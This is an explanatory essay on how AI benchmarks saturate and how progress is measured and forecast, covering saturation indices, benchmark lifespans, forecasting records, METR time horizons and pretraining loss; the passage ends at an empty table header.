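Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original as a legacy test. It gives no error rate for the new version, so although the refinement probably raised the ceiling, the ceiling is still unknown. A language model also decides whether each answer matches the key and may occasionally reject a correct one, which adds some uncertainty.

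### The best score so far

An analyst who has no reliable human score or error rate can use the best score so far as the ceiling. This requires no outside information, but the best model's distance to the ceiling is always zero, so the useful measure is how close the other leading models' scores are to the best one.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a saturation index on this idea. Citing Wei and colleagues, they avoid human baselines because these are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are just as hard to tell apart statistically but score well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new type of model arrives.

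Scores can stagnate far below 100% because a question separates models only if its difficulty is close to their ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses this idea as the basis for a theoretical model of how benchmarks lose their value. If four-fifths of a test's questions are easy for all the leading models and the rest are too hard for any of them, the models all score about 80%, however much they would differ on questions of intermediate difficulty.

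The index uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n. Scores are written as fractions, so 92% is 0.92. The first step estimates how far apart two scores might be through luck in the choice of questions:

noise = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

The second step divides the spread of the top five by this noise, and the third turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

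R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the spread grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The noise is 7.2 points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.93, so saturation is very high.

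The standard formula for sampling error divides by n, while this one divides by √n. With the standard formula, the noise in the example is only 1.3 points, R is 1.56 and the index is 0.09, which counts as low saturation. Using √n treats the 1,000 questions as if there were about 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose it for a practical rather than a statistical reason. Some of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would hardly ever count as saturated if the formula used the full number. Even the standard formula probably overstates the noise, because the models all answer the same questions. An unusually hard selection lowers all their scores together, so it has less effect on the gaps between them.

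The team tested how much this choice matters across its 60 text-based benchmarks. With the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92). But only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five ranging from very low to very high. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

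With √n, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation. The share rises from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant. A regression on several properties together did suggest an effect of age, and also of the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the effect of size is built into the index, since more questions mean less noise and therefore a lower index for the same spread of scores.

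Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping test questions private protects a benchmark from saturation, and they reasonably advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, or eight according to another copy of the paper. With so few, only a large difference between private and public benchmarks would show up reliably, so secrecy may well help somewhat.

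The index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, not how close they are to 100%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, the leading models scored only about 79%, but their scores were so close together that the index is 0.99. The same spread gives a lower index near 100% than near 50%, because sampling noise is greatest for scores around 50%. On a test with 1,000 questions, a 2-point spread gives an index of 0.98 if the scores are 51% and 49%, but 0.72 if they are 99% and 97%.

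A high index alone can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of the highest attainable score, which depends on errors in the answer key and on faulty grading, such as the tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject working solutions. If a perfect model could score 98% on LiveBench, the benchmark has stagnated at 79% and better models could still pull ahead, but if a fifth of its official answers were wrong, the same scores would indicate saturation.

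## How soon do benchmarks reach their ceiling, and can the date be predicted?

The best-known chart of benchmark lifespans comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which presented an online platform where people write test questions that current models get wrong. To show why researchers needed the platform, the paper charted how quickly AI systems had caught up with people on popular benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues wrote that catching up used to take decades but now took "just a few years".

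Each line on the chart starts at −1, which stands for the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Human performance is 0:

position = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

On SuperGLUE, systems started almost 20 points behind people, so a system 10 points behind would be at about −0.5, and one 2 points ahead at about +0.1. Adding 1 to the position gives the share of the initial gap closed since launch, with the human score as the ceiling. A steep line therefore means that systems quickly closed a large share of that gap, which takes only a small gain in points if the gap was small.

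Kiela and three colleagues added newer tests to the chart in a 2023 blog post for the company Contextual AI. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the extended chart, with 12 benchmarks from 1998 to 2023 and a starting point of −100 instead of −1.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | 1998 | More than 15 years |
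| Switchboard | Transcribing phone calls | 1990s | More than 15 years |
| ImageNet | Labelling images | 2009 | About 3 or 6 years |
| GLUE | Language tasks | 2018 | About a year |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 2018 | About a year |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | 2019 | 13 to 18 months |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 2021 | Under 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2023 | About 15 months |
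| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 2025 | 8 to 20 months |

The figures for MNIST, Switchboard, GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 come from *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*. ImageNet has two figures because the date when systems reached human level depends on whether they are compared with an untrained or a trained person. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), systems took three years to go from the untrained level to the trained level, which they reached around 2015.

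Sources disagree about how long SuperGLUE lasted. Contextual AI says it fell "even faster" than GLUE. But VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that the benchmark came out in late 2019 and that systems first beat the human score in January 2021, and Esposito and Zhang give a figure of eighteen months. SuperGLUE probably lasted a little longer than GLUE, as its makers had intended.

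On GPQA Diamond, the best score rose from 33% to the expert level of 70% within 15 months, according to an International AI Safety Report figure reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 models reached or approached the human score on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, and on AIME, a mathematics contest.

GPQA remained useful after models matched human experts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" only in May 2026, more than a year later and two and a half years after the benchmark's release.

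### Have lifespans shortened?

The drop in lifespan from more than 15 years to about one is too large to dismiss. MNIST wasn't unusually hard for its time, since its creators already reported error rates below 1% in 1998. But the lifespans of newer benchmarks depend heavily on how hard their creators chose to make them.

Starting scores affect how soon a benchmark nears its ceiling, even when the speed of progress is the same. If the log-odds of the best score rise by 2 a year, close to the rate on Humanity's Last Exam, the score takes 16 months to reach 90% from 40%, but 41 months from 1%.

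Makers can set this starting score deliberately. In one task on the Dynabench site, a writer sees a passage and must write a statement that fools the current model about whether the passage supports it. Other people check that the answer is right. Systems that scored above 90% on SNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of questions written this way. Epoch AI suggests even using problems that nobody has solved, as one branch of FrontierMath already does. Kiela's formula doesn't work for such a test, because the human score is zero and models can't start below it.

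*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot benchmark saturated when the best robot-control program is expected to score at least 50% on nine-tenths of its tasks. RoboTwin 2.0, released in June 2025, has a version with tidy scenes and a version with randomised ones. An existing program already saturated the tidy version on the day of release, while the randomised version took 16 months to saturate. The same makers released both versions at the same time, so the difference comes from difficulty.

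Over the whole series of robot benchmarks, lifespans show no clear trend. LIBERO, from 2023, lasted at most 12 months, and the two parts of SimplerEnv, from 2024, lasted 7 and 21 months. Robot-control programs improved greatly in this period, but benchmark makers kept raising the difficulty. Yang and colleagues estimate that any given program's odds of success are about 1,200 times lower on the median task in RoboDojo, released in July 2026, than on the median task in LIBERO. Contextual AI noticed something similar in language tests. After SuperGLUE, the lines on its chart became slightly less steep, partly because researchers built much harder tests and partly because they began to test models with few or no worked examples.

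Comparing tests with similar starting scores is a fairer way to check whether lifespans are getting shorter. When MATH was released in March 2021, the best score was 6.9%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the record in June 2023 as 69.6% without calculators, and a reader's comment adds that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% by August with a code interpreter, a rise of 2.7 points a month since the test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which started at 8%, have risen by 3.1 points a month, also with tools, and those on ARC-AGI-2, which started at 3%, by about 5. These are only three famous tests, and faulty answers have probably held back scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The results suggest that scores on hard tests rise somewhat faster now than in 2021, but the change is much smaller than the fifteenfold one since MNIST.

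Averages over many benchmarks can exaggerate how much benchmark lifespans have shortened. Suppose researchers release three tests in January 2025 that will take one, three and five years to reach their ceiling. In December 2026, the average lifespan of the tests that have reached it is one year, while the true average for all three is three years. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) separates benchmarks on which some model has reached 80% from those on which none has, and expects many of the unsolved ones to be solved within one or two years. An accurate average has to include the unsolved benchmarks too, with each one's age so far counted as a minimum lifespan. Even among benchmarks more than five years old, nearly half fell short of high saturation on the index that Akhtar and colleagues built.

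### Fitting a curve to one benchmark

Suppose the best score on test C, another invented benchmark, is 4% at launch, 7% after 6 months, 12% after 12 months and 20% after 18 months. To predict when it will reach 90%, an analyst fits three curves to these scores: an S-curve that levels off at 100%, an S-curve that levels off at 50%, and a straight line.

| Years since launch | Actual score (%) | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 50% | Straight line |
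|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 19.9 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| 2.5 | ? | 45 | 36 | 29 |
| 4.5 | ? | 90 | 49 | 51 |

Both S-curves pass within half a point of every score, which is less than the scores would likely vary with a different sample of questions. But one curve reaches 90% after four and a half years, and the other never does. Early on, an S-curve grows at a nearly constant percentage rate whatever its ceiling, so the scores can't show where it will level off until the curve starts to bend. These four scores all come before the bend.

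Fixing the ceiling at 100% in advance helps, but the predicted date is still imprecise. If the first score had been 5% and the last 18%, the same method would predict a score of 90% at 5.3 years. With scores of 3% and 22%, it would predict 3.9 years. Errors of one or two points in the scores can therefore move the date by 1.4 years.

A straight-line forecast can be too late or too early. A line through the first four scores reaches 90% after 8.2 years, far later than the S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. A line drawn near the middle of that curve, where it is steepest, predicts later scores that are too high. The curve passes through 45%, 60% and 73% at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 years, and a line through those points reaches an impossible 101% at 4.5 years, when the curve is at 90%. Gains shrink near the top because few failed tasks remain and they tend to be the hardest.

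The same problem occurs with real series. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to frontier series. Two kinds of S-curve and a straight line fitted the seven records on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, almost equally well. The best-fitting curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levelled off at 104%.

### How forecasts have fared

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the results for June 2022. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions.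 Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video test, and somewhat slower on an image recognition test with deliberately misleading pictures.

Google published the 50.3% score on the forecasts' target date. The previous record on MATH was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the MATH forecast would have been almost 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. When scores rise in steps, the accuracy of a forecast for a single date depends on whether that date falls before or after a step.

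The result was still a real surprise. Hypermind's forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. By the end of 2024 the best score was 94.8%, according to the outcome of Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

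Forecasts improved after the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the June 2023 scores himself, and the results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time, perhaps partly because the platform limited how wide a forecast could be.

Another tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction across many topics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities they gave to the scores that models later achieved. The experts gave 21% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 44% for the reading test QuALITY, while the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance to AI systems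 reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, individuals did no better than a program that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about slow-moving subjects such as energy, so this doesn't show that the program would have predicted the jump on MATH.

Forecasters haven't always been too cautious about AI. Open Philanthropy cites a review of 64 AI questions from July 2021 that found weak, inconclusive signs that people had expected faster progress than occurred.

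#### Predicting the size of the next record

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) noticed that in speedrunning, where people compete to finish video games quickly, the improvements from one world record to the next tend to shrink in a regular way. They then looked for the same pattern in 1,552 records on 435 AI benchmarks, collected from Papers With Code.

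Their model measures improvements in log-odds and sets the typical size of the nth improvement on a benchmark proportional to n^−0.57, so the tenth is about a quarter as large as the first. To test the model, they hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. The typical error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because the hidden result was always an improvement.

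The model doesn't predict when the next record on a benchmark will come, so it can't date saturation, but it does show roughly how unusual a jump is. The jump on MATH from about 7% to 50.3% was a gain of 2.6 in log-odds, roughly 12 times the typical first improvement. With Erdil and Sevilla's fitted values, a first improvement has about a 1 in 60 chance of being that large, and later improvements have a smaller chance. Their conclusion that sudden large gains were rare but possible holds up well.

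In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted scores from the amount of computing used in training. When he extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computing, his average error was 6 points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied tasks, but 18 points for single tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, so broad benchmarks are easier to predict than narrow ones. A forecaster who wants a date from this method also has to guess when a developer will train the larger model. The method also doesn't account for later reasoning models, which gain much of their performance from computing done while they answer.

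#### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict the year's best scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of the 421 participants with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
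| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. Most participants were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, which may be why they were less cautious than the forecasters of 2021.

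Some participants overestimated the SWE-bench Verified result, putting it near 90%, because they expected scores to climb quickly once they reached the steep part of an S-curve. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* was also too high. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, since it puts the error rate at 5% to 10%, and various models had together solved 87% of the problems it ran.

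The score rose by only 9 points that year, so at the same pace, the forecast that missed by 7 points would have come true about nine months late. The miss on Cybench was 20 points, but at that test's faster pace it amounted to only five months. Score forecasts can therefore look most accurate near the ceiling, where date forecasts are worst.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) gave December 2026 as its best guess for when models would score 90% on Cybench, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. It forecast that models would match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but they did so about a year earlier. Its highest forecast for Cybench in January 2026 was 66%, but models had already reached 82%.

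There is less evidence for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a new survey by AI Digest, but the year isn't over. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews predictions made in mid-January. One was about the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. By early March, that prediction already looked clearly too conservative.

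Yang and colleagues put their four robot benchmarks on a common scale and expect RoboDojo to saturate around September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028. They assume that the best programs will keep improving at the pace since June 2026, which is about ten times the earlier pace and is based on only a few months of data. Such a pace can change quickly. On the randomised version of RoboTwin 2.0, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, and extrapolating from that period would have predicted that the benchmark would never saturate. The score then rose to 76% between August and October 2026.

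The forecast of September 2027 may be too late. The best program in the fitted data scores 42% on RoboDojo, but Anthropic reports 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, a general language model. Yang and colleagues left it out of the fit because nobody has published its results task by task. However, the three language models in the fit scored 7 to 9 points lower than predicted on tasks that need precision or many steps. If Claude Fable 5.2 has the same weakness, its average could keep rising for some time before it succeeds half the time on nine-tenths of the tasks.

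## Is a point gained at 40% worth the same as a point gained at 90%?

Between 2025 and 2026, progress on ARC-AGI-2 held steady when measured in points, sped up when measured by half-life, and slowed down when measured in log-odds. To choose between these descriptions, an analyst would have to know how much ability a point represents at different places on the scale, which leaderboards don't record.

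Ranking models takes less information than measuring how fast they improve. If one model scores 60% and another 50% on the same test, the first is probably better at whatever the test measures. Squaring every score or taking its logarithm preserves this order but changes the distances between scores. For example, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are evenly spaced, but their squares, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, are not. Degrees Celsius are more informative than a ranking because one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about leaps or slowdowns need a scale with equal units like this, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. A claim that one model is twice as capable as another also needs a true zero, which Celsius lacks.

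### How the mix of tasks shapes a curve

Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one level each year, and the model solves every task up to its level and none above it. Three invented tests have 100 tasks each, with different numbers of tasks at levels 1 to 5:

| Test | Tasks at each level | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
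| Crowded middle | 5, 10, 70, 10, 5 | 5% | 15% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Empty middle | 45, 5, 0, 5, 45 | 45% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 100% |

Ability rose at the same steady rate throughout. But someone who saw only the crowded test would report a breakthrough in the third year and a slowdown afterwards, while someone who saw only the empty one would report almost no progress for three years and then a leap.

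On the even test, a point at 40% represents as much ability as a point at 90%. On the crowded test, gaining one level of ability raises the score from 15% to 85%, and gaining the next raises it from 85% to 95%, so a point at 90% represents seven times as much ability as a point at 40%. On the empty test, a point just above 50% represents nine times as much ability as a point at 90%.

The scoring rule can change the shape of a curve too. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that effects like this explain many cases in which larger language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly. When they rescored arithmetic answers with partial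 credit, the gains looked much smoother. They compared models by size rather than date, but an all-or-nothing rule distorts a score history in the same way. The jump can still matter to users, since someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with nine of its ten digits right.

### Do benchmark scores have units?

In February 2026 the researcher Lizka Vaintrob argued that most benchmark scores lack natural units, so much of the mathematics people do with them has no real meaning. Benchmark makers choose the tasks and their weights, usually without any principle that would make equal gains in score match equal gains in ability. Vaintrob accepts that people can use such scores to roughly rank models and to see when a model passes a milestone. But she doesn't think a bend in the curve shows that progress has slowed, or that a high score shows that AI is more than halfway to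 superhuman coding. She also warns against extending the trend line.

Her main example is FrontierMath, which she describes as a set of 300 problems. A model that scores 50% has solved 150 of them, but that doesn't mean AI is halfway to automating mathematics. If the best score jumps by 20 points, models have solved 60 more problems. A new training method might have made them better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems might all have required one skill that earlier models lacked, and someone has to look at the problems to find out.

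On FrontierMath, even the ranking of models can depend on the mix of easier and harder problems. Vaintrob describes one model that solves about 40% of the problems in the easier tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, and another that solves 60% and 5%. If the benchmark had 300 easier problems and 100 of the hardest, the second model would lead by 46% to 35%. With 100 easier problems and 300 of the hardest, the first would lead by 25% to 19%.

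Vaintrob's argument shows that a bend in one curve is weak evidence about ability. The argument is less convincing when many unrelated tests bend at once, because their makers are unlikely to have all concentrated their tasks at the same level of difficulty. But she doubts that benchmarks are that unrelated, and suspects that 20 of them may amount to about three independent measurements.

One reader replied that people already judge each other by percentages correct, and that this sorts them into jobs reasonably well. But schools and employers mostly use exam results to rank people or set a pass mark, not to conclude that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4. Exam results also predict how people will do at work because certain skills tend to go together in people, which may not be true of AI models. The reader also suggested measuring the share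 of people whom a model outperforms on a useful task. That number has a clear meaning, but a one-point gain needn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and the number stops at 100% once the model beats everyone.

Another reader proposed treating every benchmark as a set of matches between models, in which the higher score wins, and calculating ratings as in chess. The spacing of tasks within each benchmark then matters much less, and a gap in ratings corresponds to definite odds that one model will outscore another. However, the method ignores the margin of victory, so the ratings don't measure how much better the winner is. A model that leads by one point on all 20 benchmarks has the same record as a model that leads by 40 points on each.

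People may also trust a scale because it predicts well. If scores have followed a straight line on it for years, and extending the line keeps giving correct forecasts, the scale is useful for forecasting whatever its units are. But good predictions can't show which scale has equal steps, because anyone who correctly predicts a series of numbers has also predicted their logarithms. A forecast that task length will double every four months is also a forecast that its logarithm will rise steadily, although task length plots as a steep curve and its logarithm as a straight line.

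### What log-odds repairs

A small gain at 90% is worth about 2.7 times as much as the same gain at 40% if all the tasks are equally hard and the chance of success follows the S-shaped curve that underlies log-odds.

Converting scores to log-odds does not remove the distortion caused by the mix of tasks. On the crowded test, the gains in the second, third and fourth years were 10, 70 and 10 points. In log-odds they are 1.2, 3.5 and 1.2, so the third-year gain is still about three times as large as the gains before and after it, down from seven times. On the empty test, the third year is flat in both units. On the even test, where points were already a fair measure, log-odds makes the yearly gains slightly uneven.

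The S-shaped curve is an assumption. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, other curves can fit benchmark results just as well, and each would space the models differently. It adds that even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not be a scale for mathematical ability, which might rise faster or slower than the answers improve.

One proposal uses the spread of task lengths in a benchmark to convert scores into ability. Suppose the time a person needs for each task follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 hour and about two-thirds of tasks between 15 minutes and 4 hours. If a model solves every task up to some length and none longer, that length is 15 minutes at a score of 16%, 1 hour at 50%, 4 hours at 84% and 16 hours at 98%. The 34 points from 50% to 84% and the 14 points from 84% to 98% therefore both represent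 a fourfold increase in task length.

An analyst could fit such a curve to a benchmark's early scores and check whether later scores fall below it. Task lengths on SWE-bench Verified seem to have roughly the right distribution for this. But faulty tasks would also hold down later scores, and the person who proposed the method concedes that one benchmark gives only a weak signal. The method also works only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how difficult it is for models.

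### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, builds its best-known measure on human time. It gives a set of tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long, not that it works for nearly five hours.

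METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or about eightfold growth per year. METR revised the measure again in November, adding far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

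Vaintrob counts time horizons among the measures with more natural units. An hour means the same thing everywhere on the scale, but equal increases in hours may not reflect equal increases in ability. In the data that *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. Counting doublings instead gives a gain of 1.3, which is more believable.

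The essay also finds that the percentage of METR's tasks a model solves rises by about 6 points with each doubling of its horizon. METR's set therefore works much like the even test above, with doublings of human time as its levels. METR's logarithmic chart is close to an ordinary score history, and a straight line on it supports claims about steady progress in ability only if each doubling is an equally large step.

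Some doublings of the time horizon are much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress on METR's chart would appear to speed up as models passed through this range, even if they were improving steadily.

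Combining different kinds of task may also distort the results. The easiest quarter of METR's set consists mostly of very short software actions, and the rest mostly of longer projects. On longer projects, a small difference in ability between models should produce a larger difference in success rate. If a project needs ten actions in a row, raising the success rate of each action from 90% to 95% raises the project's success rate from 35% to 60%. According to the essay, METR's trend turns upwards at about the point where models move from short actions to longer projects. The turn may therefore come partly from the change in tasks, although a real speed-up at that point would look the same.

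The method can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. In the essay, changing those failures to successes lowered the model's estimated horizon by about 25%. A perfect record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, and the curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Human times are uncertain too, because they depend on who does the task. METR's own engineers were roughly ten times faster than its paid testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts along with successful ones would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version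 of the analysis, as expected, because doubling every task's length would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the growth rate.

A time horizon has no maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits how well METR can measure it. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail most of them. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Suppose a model solves 70% of 16-hour tasks and the set contains nothing longer. Its horizon is about 43 hours if each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, but about 69 hours if each doubling lowers them by 0.4. The results on shorter tasks may not be precise enough to distinguish these slopes.

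Longer tasks postpone the problem but make the unit less certain. Few people can spend weeks on a test task, so evaluators have to estimate more of the human completion times. METR already used rough estimates for tasks that no tester completed. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities relevant to AI research as also getting harder to measure.

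### Prediction loss

Prediction loss can be measured without human times or pass marks. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. An evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was 50%.

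OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, so developers should use loss to track progress and to inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, to which the last column here adds the matching probabilities:

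| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR fitted a line with one bend to these data, which come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

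The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the earlier period, when loss fell in one early step and then hardly moved. GPT-4 had already reached 0.91 in March 2023, and o3 was still at about 0.90 two years later. Starting at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 would give a slower earlier pace and a much larger speed-up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the delayed gains then arrived together. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 per year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace.

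Part of the long flat stretch may also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the record may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. If the new method used 10% fewer tokens and the model predicted the whole text equally well, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. That increase is larger than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so leaving it uncorrected would hide real progress.

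Even a perfectly measured loss need not rise or fall in proportion to ability. Reaction time in people has a true zero and equal units, and it correlates weakly with intelligence, but nobody thinks that someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent. In OpenAI's case, the trend in loss changes slope where the trends in broader measures don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's possible explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

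Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own record. His main objection is that loss reflects only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan uses, with scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI, Epoch AI's joined scale:

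| Model | Loss | Capability score |
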